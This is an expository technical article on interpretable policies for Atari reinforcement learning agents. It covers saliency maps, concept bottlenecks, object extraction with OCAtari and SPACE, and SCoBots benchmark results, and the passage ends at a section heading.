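# Interpretable representations for Atari agents: splitting a policy into human-readable steps

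## Atari agents and how a policy can be split into readable steps

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. A program acts, receives a reward, and adjusts the network so that actions with better outcomes become more likely. Atari video games have been a standard test of the technique for more than a decade. The resulting agents often play well, but nobody can understand their decisions by inspecting the network, because each decision depends on more than a million numbers.

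Interpretable representations are meant to make an Atari agent's policy readable. They convert the screen image into named quantities, such as the height of the ball or its distance from the paddle. A decision tree, a list of rules or a formula then picks the joystick action from those quantities. How much this helps people understand the agent depends on how closely the readable version matches the agent and whether people can follow it.

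### The games and the deep agent

Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) introduced the usual software for this work in *The Arcade Learning Environment*. The software wraps an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977, and turns each game into a reinforcement learning problem. The emulator produces 60 frames a second, each 160 pixels wide and 210 high, in a palette of 128 colours. The agent responds with a joystick input. The reward is typically the change in score since the previous frame, and an episode runs from the game's reset to its end. In Pong, for instance, the agent gains a point when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle and loses one when the ball gets past its own.

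The joystick allows 18 inputs. *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* (2021) lists them as doing nothing, pressing the fire button, pushing the stick in one of eight directions, and pushing it in one of those directions with the button down. Few games need all of them; in Pong, for example, only moving the paddle up or down makes a difference.

A policy is the rule that maps what the agent has observed to an action, or to a probability for each action. A good policy needs more than one frame, since a still image of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) therefore gave their network the last four frames, each in grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 brightness values per decision. Their agent chose an action only every few frames, and the emulator repeated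 its last action in between.

The network that processes this stack is small by present standards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) implements it in about twenty lines of code. Three convolutional layers scan the images for local patterns, a layer of 512 units combines the results, and the output layer gives one number per action. With six actions, the network has roughly 1.7 million adjustable weights. From here on, "deep agent" means an agent whose network goes straight from pixels to actions in this way. Occasionally a single unit in such a network has a recognisable function. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Petroski Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) describes one that responds to submarines in the diving game Seaquest, but this doesn't show what the rest of the network does with the signal.

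Two training methods come up constantly. The deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues introduced in the same 2013 paper, estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each situation $s$: the total future reward to expect from taking that action and playing as well as possible afterwards. Training pushes each estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is a factor that makes later rewards count for less. The program stores past moves and learns from random samples of them, because consecutive frames are too alike to be good training data. While learning, it sometimes acts at random so as to try things out; otherwise it takes the action with the largest value. Mnih and colleagues also cut every reward down to +1, 0 or −1 during training. This let them use one set of training parameters for all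 games, but it also means that the agent cannot tell a large prize from a small one.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and let $\hat{A}$ be the estimate of how much better than expected that action turned out. PPO maximises the average of

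$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big).$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, raising the probability of a good action by more than a fifth in one round of updates does not increase the objective any further. Keeping the updates small prevents one lucky batch of games from ruining the policy.

The policy to be explained depends partly on the training algorithm. Petroski Such and colleagues compared agents trained with seven algorithms and found differences between the learned policies that the scores did not show. In Seaquest, some of the algorithms produced agents with the same mediocre behaviour, while another produced an agent that reached quite different parts of the game. An explanation of one Atari agent may therefore not hold for another, even one with the same score.

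In the original Arcade Learning Environment, the same actions always led to the same frames. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) points out that an algorithm could therefore score highly by memorizing a sequence of moves. Such a policy has no reasons to extract, because it need not react to what happens on screen, such as the movement of the ball. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) proposed "sticky actions" as a remedy. With a certain probability, usually 25 percent, the environment ignores the agent's choice and repeats the previous action. Results from before and after this change are not directly comparable.

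### What saliency maps show and leave out

Before readable policies became common, researchers mostly tried to explain deep agents with saliency maps, which colour the parts of the screen that influence a decision. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred a small patch of the frame, ran the network again, and computed

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2,$$

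where $\pi_u$ stands for the network's raw scores for the actions, $I$ for the original input and $I'$ for the blurred one. Doing this patch by patch gives a heat map. The maps can expose a cheat. The researchers trained some agents on frames with extra pixels that gave away an expert's move, and the maps picked these agents out although their play looked normal. They then asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. The share who correctly chose the one that did not rely on the extra pixels rose from 35.5 percent with video alone to 58.1 percent with the maps added.

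The maps show which parts of the screen matter to a policy, but not how the policy uses them. The formula squares the changes and adds them up over all actions, so the result doesn't show which action became more likely. A Pong policy that steers the paddle towards the ball and one that steers it away could both produce a bright spot on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues acknowledged this limit and wrote that researchers would need several techniques to get at the "how" and "why" of a policy.

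People tend to explain an agent's behaviour from saliency maps without testing the explanation. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agent behaviour that rested on such maps, and found further experimental evidence for only three. They then tested some popular claims using versions of the games whose internal state they could edit. One was that Breakout agents aim at the "tunnel", a gap in the brick wall that lets the ball get behind it. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the bright region did not reliably move with the tunnel. In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's figure. Scrambling the score hurt the agent's play but left the saliency pattern nearly unchanged. These tests show that explanations drawn from a map are guesses that each need their own experiment, but they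 cover only two games and one type of agent, so they do not show that every map misleads.

### The chain from frames to action

The alternative is to build a policy whose intermediate results already have names. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, lay it out as a chain:

frames → object-centric state → relational concepts → action

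The object-centric state is a list of the objects on the screen with their properties. In the agents that Delfosse and colleagues built, the properties include each object's type, its position now and one step earlier, its width and height, and its colour. A relational concept is a named quantity computed from one or more of these objects, such as a distance or a speed. The last component, the action selector, turns the concepts into a joystick input.

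An invented frame of Pong illustrates the whole chain of steps. The vertical coordinate y is the distance in pixels from the top of the screen, so a smaller y means a higher position.

| Step | What it contains in the invented frame |
|---|---|
| Frames | The latest screen images |
| Object-centric state | Paddle at y = 95, ball at y = 80 |
| Relational concept | Paddle y minus ball y = 15 |
| Action | UP |

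Suppose the action selector chooses UP if the ball is more than 4 pixels above the paddle, DOWN if it is more than 4 pixels below, and otherwise stays put. If the ball is 15 pixels above the paddle, the selector chooses UP, and anyone can check the reason by comparing 15 with 4.

Readable steps help most when something goes wrong. If the object detector wrongly reports the ball at y = 110, the difference becomes −15 and the paddle moves down, away from the ball, but anyone who compares the list of objects with the screen will see the error at once. If the positions and the difference are correct and the paddle still moves down, the fault is in the selector. If every step is correct but the paddle keeps arriving late, a concept is probably missing, because the difference in height does not include the ball's movement. Adding the ball's velocity would supply this information. For example, if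 the ball moved from y = 84 to y = 80 in one step, its velocity would be −4 pixels per step.

The relational step matters a great deal for an ordinary decision tree, even though the difference adds nothing that the two positions do not already contain. Such a tree compares one quantity at a time with a fixed number. Given only the two positions, it has to approximate "the ball is above the paddle" with many cases: ball above 50 and paddle below 50, ball above 60 and paddle below 60, and so on. With the difference as an input, the tree needs only one condition.

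The idea of giving an Atari agent objects as input is as old as the benchmark. In 2012, Bellemare and colleagues tried a method called DISCO, which detected objects on the screen and passed their class, position and velocity to a simple learning algorithm. It did poorly, particularly on games they had not tuned it for. They also tried giving the algorithm the console's 128 bytes of working memory, which contain the true state of the game, but this did not beat the image-based methods. A short and accurate description of the game is evidently not enough if the rest of the policy cannot use it in that form. Extracting reliable objects from a frame is a separate problem, which the next section covers.

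The chain owes its structure to the concept bottleneck, a layer of named quantities through which all information must pass on its way to the decision. Koh and colleagues set out the general version for prediction tasks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). In the notation of *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the model is a composition

$$f(x) = q(h(x)),$$

where $h$ computes the concepts from the input $x$ and $q$ computes the output from the concepts alone. The word "alone" carries the definition. Some models predict concepts and also let the raw input reach the output by another route, a side channel. In a model like that the concepts may be correct and still have little to do with the decision.

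A true bottleneck also lets a person overwrite one concept and see what the decision would have been. A side channel would make this test unreliable. In the Pong frame, setting the difference to −15 must turn UP into DOWN, and if the action stayed the same, some other quantity would be determining it. Delfosse and colleagues use two such layers in sequence, one for objects and one for relations. Their action selector may also use simple object properties, such as an object's height, which preserves the bottleneck because these are also named quantities. The bottleneck cannot guarantee that a concept computes the quantity it is named for, so that must be checked separately.

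### Copying an agent and training a new one

Research on readable policies has two different goals, which papers do not always distinguish. One is to explain an existing deep agent. Researchers train a simpler model to copy the agent's actions, a procedure known as distillation, and then study the copy. The measure of success for this goal is fidelity, meaning how closely the copy reproduces the agent's decisions, not how well it plays. If the copy plays better because it lacks one of the agent's bad habits, it hides behavior that an explanation should reveal.

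The other goal is to build a new agent that is readable from the start. It learns its rules from the reward, possibly without any deep agent, so there may be no original policy to match. The relevant questions are then how well the new agent plays and how easily a person can follow it.

The same technique can be used to produce a readable policy or to explain an existing network, and the two goals are easily confused. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for a short program that behaved as much like the network as possible. They list smoother driving and easier transfer to environments outside the training set among the programs' merits. These are advantages for someone who wants a readable driver, but they are also ways in which the program differs from the network,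 and so a reason for caution in using it to explain the network. The network is better described here as the program's teacher. A similar concern applies to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which concludes that its tree programs "match" the deep agents they came from. This claim is about the trade-off between interpretability and performance, and equal performance does not establish that the programs make the same decisions as the agents.

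Delfosse and colleagues fall somewhere in between. They train a small neural network with PPO to choose actions from the concepts, then distil it into a decision tree. The small network never receives any pixels. The deep agents in their experiments are trained separately for comparison, so the tree cannot count as an explanation of them, even where both share a fault, such as the Pong shortcut described in a later section.

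When the goal is a new agent, copying an existing policy can also lower performance. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) compares VIPER, a widely used method for distilling a policy into a tree, with OMDT, which searches directly for the best tree of a given size. On Frozen Lake, a small grid task, with trees at most three conditions deep, OMDT reached a normalised return of 0.96 and VIPER 0.67. With a fourth level, both reached 1.00. A plausible reason is that a very small tree cannot represent the whole policy it is copying, and the parts that are easiest to copy may not be the parts that produce the reward. Frozen Lake is far simpler than any Atari game, so the gap there would probably differ in size.

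### The basic measures

Action agreement is the simplest measure of fidelity. It is the share of situations in which the copy and the original choose the same action:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{situations with the same action}}{\text{all situations tested}}.$$

The result depends heavily on which situations are tested. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a version of this measure, called "policy accuracy," for CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. It uses an even grid with ten steps for each dimension of the state. A grid gives situations that never occur in play the same weight as common ones. Taking frames from the original agent's games avoids this, but leaves out situations that only the copy's mistakes would lead to. Agreement is also easy to reach when one action is very common, so a copy that never moves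 scores 70 percent if the original Pong agent stays put in 70 percent of frames.

Return is the total reward an agent collects in an episode, usually averaged over many episodes. Agreement between two agents doesn't reliably predict whether their returns will be similar. Two Pong agents that start moving towards the ball a few frames apart will disagree on those frames and still both hit the ball back. A copy that agrees with its original 99 percent of the time may lose every point if the disagreements fall just before the ball arrives.

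Because scores differ so much between games, researchers usually convert returns to a human-normalised score:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}.$$

On the human-normalized scale, random play gets 0 and the human reference gets 100. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) explain in *From Pixels to Actions* that the reference for the 2015 DQN results was a professional games tester. In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues report returns of 16.4 for their deep agent, −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for the human, which gives the agent a normalized score of about 105. The same formula gives their deep agent more than 2,100 in Boxing, because the human reference there is 4.3 points, barely above the 0.1 of random play. An average over games that includes such a value is a poor measure of performance in the others. The score also depends on which human is the reference.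 In Seaquest, the beginner whom Bellemare and colleagues tested averaged 156 points, while the human reference in the table of Delfosse and colleagues is 20,182.

Clarity is harder to measure. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, note that the field has no clear definition of an interpretable policy and that tests with people are expensive. Researchers often use size as a proxy. The number of rules, or of leaves in a tree (the end points, which hold the actions), measures how much a person must read to know the whole policy. Average decision path length is the number of conditions the policy checks before it reaches an action, averaged over the frames of actual play. It measures the work of following one decision. The invented Pong selector has three leaves. It checks one condition when it chooses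 UP and two otherwise, so if it chooses UP in 30 percent of frames, the average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7.

A tree can have thousands of leaves and still a short average path, if most frames reach a leaf after only a few branches. Such a policy is easy to follow in ordinary play but nearly impossible to check as a whole. Neither leaf count nor path length measures how hard a single condition is to understand, so a condition that weighs six quantities against each other counts the same as "the ball is above the paddle". A more direct test is to ask people to use the policy. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 participants received a tree, a decision list and a simple neural network for CartPole, and had to predict what each would do in five sample situations.

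## Extracting objects from the screen

A readable policy starts with a list of the objects on the screen, and every later step depends on that list. A program can read the objects from the console's memory or find them in the image with hand-written colour rules or a trained neural network. These methods differ in accuracy, speed and how much a person has to supply for each game. Most published scores for readable Atari agents rely on objects read from memory, which a deep agent never receives as input.

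### Reading memory and matching colours

The agents with two concept bottlenecks described above, Delfosse and colleagues' SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), get their objects from the software package OCAtari. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) extends the Arcade Learning Environment to keep a list of the objects in play. The list includes type, position, size and colour, and for some games further properties such as the direction a skier faces. The software labels score and life counters separately so that users can filter them out.

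OCAtari has two modes. The image mode searches the frame for each object's colours, which works because Atari programmers had very little memory to work with and drew most objects in a few fixed colours. It settles ambiguous cases using the region where each object can appear. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle has the same colour as the scores but only moves between the white boundary lines. Somebody has to write these rules for each game, and the mode can only detect what is visible in the current frame.

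The memory mode reads the console's working memory instead. Games encode information there in different ways, which helps explain why the raw bytes were of so little use in the early experiments of Bellemare and colleagues. Kangaroo stores the player's height as a category code. River Raid splits a position into a grid point and an offset. Other games pack an object's type and orientation into a single byte. To work out these encodings, the researchers had people, random programs and DQN agents play while the image mode tracked the objects. They then looked for bytes whose values correlated with the objects' properties. They also changed individual bytes and watched what happened on the screen. From this they built a decoder for each game by hand. At the time of publication, the memory mode covered 44 games and the image mode 46.

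To measure accuracy, the researchers compared the two modes with each other over 500 frames of play per agent and game. They counted an object as correct if both modes placed its centre within 5 pixels. Precision is the share of objects from the memory mode that the image mode also found, and recall is the share of objects from the image mode that the memory mode also found. The F-score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

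$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

When DQN agents played, the F-score averaged 89.7 percent across the games. It was 96.5 percent on Pong but only 63.4 percent on the tank game Battle Zone.

No person labelled the frames, so these figures measure agreement between two programs. A low score doesn't always mean that the memory mode is wrong. In Ms. Pac-Man, its recall was 99.3 percent but its precision was only 72.1 percent, largely because it keeps listing ghosts that blink or overlap while the image mode loses them. Mistakes that both modes share would not lower the score, and they are possible because the researchers used the image mode to decode the memory. The overall figures can also hide low scores for particular objects. In the shooting game Assault, the F-score was 95.3 percent overall but 41.0 percent for enemy missiles, which the player has to dodge.

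The memory mode's main advantage is that it is about 50 times faster on average than the image mode. It takes a few simple operations per object, whereas the image mode has to filter the whole frame for each category. Training an agent takes millions of frames, so this difference largely explains why researchers train on objects read from memory.

### Learning to find objects without labels

Outside an emulator there is usually no memory to read, so a more general method has to find the objects in the image. SPACE, a detector published in 2020, learns to do this without labelled frames. It is a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses the image into a small set of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them.

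SPACE divides the frame into a grid. For each cell, the encoder estimates whether an object is present ($z_{pres}$), its position and size ($z_{where}$), and its appearance ($z_{what}$). A separate part of the network encodes the background. The decoder then redraws the whole frame from these numbers, and training reduces the difference between the redrawn frame and the real one. This design encourages the network to represent the image as separate objects on a background. After training, detection doesn't require the decoder, so a program just keeps the cells where $z_{pres}$ is above a threshold, such as 0.5, and converts their $z_{where}$ values into boxes.

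A network trained to redraw the frame can leave out small objects with little increase in error. The ball in Pong, for example, covers only a few pixels. This is probably one reason SPACE does badly on Atari. Delfosse, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Object Representation Learning via Motion and Object Continuity*, measured an average F-score of 38 percent over eight games, with near-total failure in Pong and Ms. Pac-Man. They also found that in Space Invaders, SPACE located the objects well but its appearance codes did not clearly distinguish types of object.

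Their remedy adds two training signals, one for each problem. For the first, a program finds the moving parts of each frame before training. A simple version is enough for Atari. It takes each pixel's most common colour over many frames as the background and treats whatever differs from it as a moving object. The resulting regions serve as provisional labels for $z_{pres}$ and $z_{where}$.

The second signal comes from continuity, since objects rarely jump or vanish between two frames. For every object $i$ in one frame and every object $j$ in the next, training computes

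$$L_{OC} = \sum_i \sum_j \lambda_{ij}\, S(i,j),$$

where $S$ is the similarity of their appearance codes. If $j$ is both the closest object to $i$ and the one that looks most like it, the program assumes that they are the same object and sets $\lambda_{ij}$ to a negative number, $-\beta$. Otherwise it sets $\lambda_{ij}$ to 1. Reducing $L_{OC}$ therefore makes the codes of the same object more alike and the codes of different objects less alike. The full objective is

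$$L = L_B + (1-\lambda)\,L_M + \lambda\,\lambda_{OC}\,L_{OC},$$

where $L_B$ is the original loss of SPACE and $L_M$ penalises boxes that do not fit the moving regions. The weight $\lambda$ shifts training between locating objects and describing them, depending on how well the model already locates them, and $\lambda_{OC}$ sets the overall strength of the continuity term. The detector needs sequences of frames only while it trains. Afterwards it can work on a single frame.

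With both signals, the average F-score rose from 38 to 85 percent. The appearance codes improved too. Given one labelled example of each type of object, a simple classifier identified 65 percent of objects correctly, about three and a half times as many as with the original codes. One weakness is a bias towards moving objects, since the motion signal does not help with stationary ones, which may also matter to the game.

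Delfosse and colleagues also tested whether agents could play well using the detector's output. They trained agents on perfect object positions, then replaced those positions with detected ones without further training. In Pong, where returns run from −21 to 21, the agents averaged 20 with perfect positions, −11 with the improved detector and −21 with plain SPACE. In Boxing, the averages were 36, 8.4 and −3.5, in the same order. A good detection score does not guarantee good play, because an F-score counts every detection equally, while a Pong agent can lose a point if the detector misses the ball once at the wrong moment.

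### A concept agent with learned objects

A policy might cope better with detection errors if it met them during training. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, built the first SCoBot that finds its own objects. It has five components:

1. SPACE, trained with the motion and continuity signals, produces a box and an appearance code for each object.
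2. A clustering algorithm groups similar codes and assigns each object to a type.
3. A tracker matches each object to the nearest one in the previous frame, which makes it possible to calculate speeds.
4. A relation extractor computes concepts such as distances and speeds.
5. A small neural network, trained with PPO, chooses the action. A program called ECLAIRE then converts the network into a set of IF-THEN rules.

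"End-to-end" here means that the chain runs from pixels to actions. The researchers still train the components separately, unlike INSIGHT, a method covered later that learns object coordinates together with the policy. They also give the detector some human help, taking the number of object types and their names from OCAtari and writing one rule for Pong and another for Boxing to discard detections outside the playing area.

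The relation extractor takes a fixed number of objects of each type. If the detector finds too many, the extractor drops those farthest from the player. If one is missing, it sets all the concepts that depend on that object to zero. This can be misleading, because zero is also a meaningful value. In the invented Pong policy from the previous section, a missing ball would produce the same values as a ball level with the paddle, so the paddle would stay put.

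Grandien and colleagues tested the detector on Pong, Boxing and Skiing. In Skiing it got only about four out of five objects right and labelled many trees as the player. They trained agents only for Pong and Boxing, because the long-delayed reward in Skiing makes it too hard even for deep agents. The table shows average returns. The maximum is 21 in Pong and 100 in Boxing.

| Agent | Pong | Boxing |
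|---|---|---|
| Network with OCAtari objects | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Network with learned objects | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules with OCAtari objects | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Rules with learned objects | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| Deep agent with pixels | 16.4 | 90.3 |

In Boxing, most of the drop in score comes from the detector. Replacing OCAtari's objects with learned ones lowers the network's score by 28 points. Converting the network into rules lowers the score by less than 2 points with OCAtari's objects, but by another 13 with the learned ones. In Pong, each step lowers the score only slightly.

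But the Pong result depends on the set-up. Grandien and colleagues tried four configurations for each game, using one or two hidden layers in the network and either all the concepts or a hand-picked selection. The table shows the configuration in which the rules with learned objects scored highest. For Pong, this used the selection, and for Boxing, the full set. With the full set in Pong, the two-layer network with learned objects still scored 16.8 but its rules scored −7.6, so in that case the loss came from converting the network into rules. Each figure comes from a single training run and five test episodes, which are too few to draw conclusions from a gap as small as that between 15.0 and 14.4. The researchers also concede that the rule sets are hard to interpret, because they contain many long rules that can contradict each other.

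Even so, 16.8 in Pong is far better than the −11 in the earlier test, where the agents had trained on perfect positions. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the concepts available to the agent, but the gap suggests that a policy can learn to handle a detector's mistakes if it trains with them.

### How much noise a policy tolerates

In the SCoBots experiments, Delfosse and colleagues tested the same question more simply by adding errors to OCAtari's object lists. They gave each object a 5 percent chance of going undetected and added random errors to its position, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels in each direction. Agents trained on these noisy lists did about as well as agents trained on clean ones in eight of nine games, and noticeably worse in the ninth, Kangaroo.

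The results with artificial noise are encouraging, but such noise is probably easier to handle than a real detector's mistakes. The noise did no visible harm in Boxing, yet Grandien and colleagues' score there fell by 28 points when they used learned objects. Random errors tend to cancel out over several frames, but averaging won't correct a detector that consistently mistakes trees for the skier.

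The test also used the neural version of the agents, not the decision trees, which may be more sensitive to position errors. The invented Pong selector, for example, has a threshold of 4 pixels. If the positions of the ball and the paddle each have an independent error of 3 pixels, the error in their difference is about 4.2 pixels. A ball exactly level with the paddle would then seem to be more than 4 pixels away in roughly 35 percent of frames, and the paddle would twitch up and down. Velocity is also the difference between two noisy positions, so its error is about 4.2 pixels per step, as large as the ball's actual speed of 4 pixels per step in the earlier example. A network can reduce the effect of noise by combining several inputs, but an ordinary tree is less able to do this because each of its conditions tests a single quantity.

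### What an object list leaves out

An accurate list of objects can still lack something the policy needs. OCAtari counts as objects only fairly small things that the player can interact with and treats the rest as background, so its list for Ms. Pac-Man leaves out the maze walls. The memory mode could not simply add them, because the console's working memory does not contain the maze. Delfosse and colleagues name mazes and platforms as a limitation of SCoBots too.

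An agent can sometimes compensate for walls missing from the list of objects. If the maze never changes, the agent will learn by trial and error where it can go. But this makes the policy harder to read. Suppose a rule has the player turn upward when its horizontal position passes 80. The reason may be a wall, but neither the rule nor the list of objects includes one, so a reader would have to compare the rule with the screen to understand it.

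Some games do not draw every object in every frame, and objects can cover each other. The image mode and detectors like SPACE temporarily lose a flickering or hidden object, while the memory mode keeps it on the list. In many games, the memory mode even lists objects that have disappeared from the screen during the short freeze after the player dies. A more realistic solution is to estimate where a missing object should be from its earlier movement, such as with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking under noise. Grandien and colleagues and the SCoBots researchers both suggest this, but neither group tried it.

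The properties listed for each object also matter. The learned lists in Grandien and colleagues' work contain only each object's type and location, so an agent playing Skiing would not receive its skier's orientation, even if the detector found every tree and flag.

### Keeping the pixels and removing the background

A milder option is to keep the image but erase everything that is not an object. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) tested four ways of doing this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*. Object masks keep the original pixels inside each object's box and blank out the rest. Binary masks fill every box with white, which also removes the object's appearance. Class masks give each type of object its own uniform shade. Planes put each type on a separate black-and-white image. In every case, the agent is an ordinary convolutional network trained with PPO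 that takes the last four masked frames as input.

The researchers compared the masks with normal pixels and with a plain object list from OCAtari. The table gives some of the returns, averaged over the middle half of the test episodes.

| Input | Ms. Pac-Man | River Raid | Breakout | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 3,174 | 7,849 | 290 | 96 |
| Object masks | 5,880 | 7,939 | 324 | 97 |
| Planes | 7,188 | 7,954 | 380 | 99 |
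| Object list | 1,697 | 3,934 | 49 | 100 |

Removing the background did not hurt performance in these four games, and it helped a great deal in Ms. Pac-Man. The object list was the best input in Boxing but by far the worst in the other three. Blüml and colleagues attribute this to the loss of spatial structure, since an image shows directly which objects are next to each other. This is plausible, but the list also covers two frames instead of four, and convolutional layers can't scan it for patterns as they can an image. Other studies report good results for object lists, but those results may depend partly on which games they chose.

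Masks have some of the same gaps as lists. In River Raid, the player flies a jet along a river, and the masks erase the riverbanks. The agents scored as well as before, presumably because they had learned the river's usual course. In a modified version with a straight river of constant width, agents with masks fell to between 2,705 and 2,932 points, while the pixel agent still scored 6,689. However, an agent that sees the background may still fail to use it well. On the second level of Ms. Pac-Man, which has a different maze, the pixel agent dropped to 168 points and the agent with object masks to 435.

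Masking makes the policy only slightly easier to understand. It guarantees that the agent does not base a decision on the erased background, but the network that turns the remaining pixels into an action is as hard to understand as before. That network contains no named concepts that a person could check or overwrite. Masking also requires locating the objects first. In these experiments, OCAtari supplied the boxes, so the scores do not include the errors of a learned detector.

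### Why memory-read objects flatter a method

Readable agents often match or beat deep agents in published comparisons. Agents given OCAtari's object positions did so in eight games in the original study, and SCoBots did so in nine. Grandien and colleagues call such comparisons unfair because the deep agent has to work from raw pixels.

An agent that reads objects from the game's memory never mistakes a tree for a skier. It gets the positions of objects that are invisible in the current frame, and it can calculate speeds without first working out which object is which. It can also spend all its training on choosing actions, whereas a deep agent has to learn both to see and to play from the same reward. These advantages rely on people who decoded each game's memory and decided which properties to list, and training times don't include their work. SCoBots trained in 7.5 hours on average and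 deep agents in 10.8, but the lower figure depends on OCAtari's fast extraction.

In Boxing, the network of Grandien and colleagues scored 93.0 with OCAtari's objects, slightly above the deep agent's 90.3, but only 65.0 with learned objects. In Pong, it also beat the deep agent with OCAtari's objects, and with learned ones it was roughly level, at 16.8 against 16.4. Two games are too few to tell how large the advantage of OCAtari's objects is in general, but in Boxing it determined which agent scored higher.

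Objects read from memory are still a reasonable choice for comparing two action selectors, such as a tree and a small network, as long as both get the same list. However, this comparison doesn't measure how well either selector would perform with a real detector.

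## Choosing the concepts and checking what they mean

Once the objects are listed, someone still has to choose which quantities the policy should compute from them. In Pong, the difference in height between paddle and ball is an obvious choice, but in Kangaroo the ladders, monkeys and thrown coconuts give many possible distances and speeds. Researchers have written concepts by hand, trained networks to recognise them from labelled examples, and asked a language model for a first draft that the agent refines through play. Learned concepts can save programming for each game, but they may not compute what their names suggest, so researchers have to check what they compute.

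### Functions written by hand

SCoBots, the agents of Delfosse and colleagues, compute their relational concepts with a fixed set of functions.

| Function | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Directed distance | The gap between two objects, separately for the horizontal and vertical directions |
| Euclidean distance | The straight-line distance between two objects |
| Trajectory | The point on one object's path that lies nearest to another object |
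| Centre | The midpoint between two objects |
| Speed | How many pixels an object moves per step |
| Velocity | The same movement, with its direction |
| Colour | A colour name, such as "red", for the object's colour values |
| Closest objects | Only the few objects nearest to the player |

Each function can apply to many objects, so the number of concepts grows quickly with the number of objects. The three moving objects in Pong form 3 pairs, but 20 objects would form 190. In Kangaroo, computing all the concepts made SCoBots slower to train than the deep agent, although SCoBots trained faster on average.

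A person can shorten the list by removing object properties, functions, particular pairs of objects or redundant actions. Delfosse and colleagues did this for all nine games in their main experiment and call the resulting agents "guided". They removed colours and Euclidean distances from every game, kept directed distances in every game except Seaquest, and kept the trajectory function only in Tennis. In Pong they also removed the opponent's paddle, to correct a fault described in a later section. These choices require knowing the game, so a guided agent starts with advice that the deep agent doesn't get.

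The researchers trained each agent with PPO on 20 million frames with sticky actions, and repeated each run with three random seeds. The table shows average returns.

| Game | Deep agent | Unguided SCoBots | Guided SCoBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 |
| Bowling | 102.2 | 106.6 | 137.4 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
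| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots at least match the deep agents in all nine games and beat them in five, including Boxing. In Boxing, however, only the unguided SCoBots beat the deep agent. The guided ones scored 69.0, well below the deep agent's 90.3. Pruning may explain the low score, because the researchers removed previous positions, speed and velocity in this game, which left the agent without any information about movement.

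In other games, human help accounts for much of the gain. The guided agents in Kangaroo and Skiing also received extra rewards designed by the researchers. Without guidance, SCoBots did as badly in Skiing as the deep agents, and worse than random play, which scores −17,098. With guidance, they closed about 83 percent of the gap between random play and the human reference score. Named concepts evidently give people a convenient way to add advice. But the deep agents got no such rewards, so the difference in scores doesn't measure what the concepts contribute on their own.

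The unguided agents allow a fairer comparison. They scored far above the deep agents in Asterix and Kangaroo, and the differences in most other games were small. However, they still got their objects from the game's memory, with the advantages described in the previous section. The deep agents may also have been poorly trained. Deep agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained on an older version of the games, without sticky actions, scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, and other settings differed, such as whether training clipped the rewards. Even so, the seventeenfold difference between the two sets of deep agents in Kangaroo suggests that the training set-up used in this comparison suited them poorly, so beating them there may not mean much.

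The researchers also removed the relational concepts, leaving only the properties of single objects. Decision trees then did worse in six of the nine games, but small neural networks did noticeably worse only in Seaquest. A network can compute the difference between two positions itself, so the relational concepts are needed mainly when the action selector is a readable decision tree.

The Seaquest results are hard to reconcile. The guided agent had no relational functions left after pruning, yet it scored more than twice as much as the unguided one. Perhaps the two experiments started from different sets of concepts.

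### Concepts learned from labels

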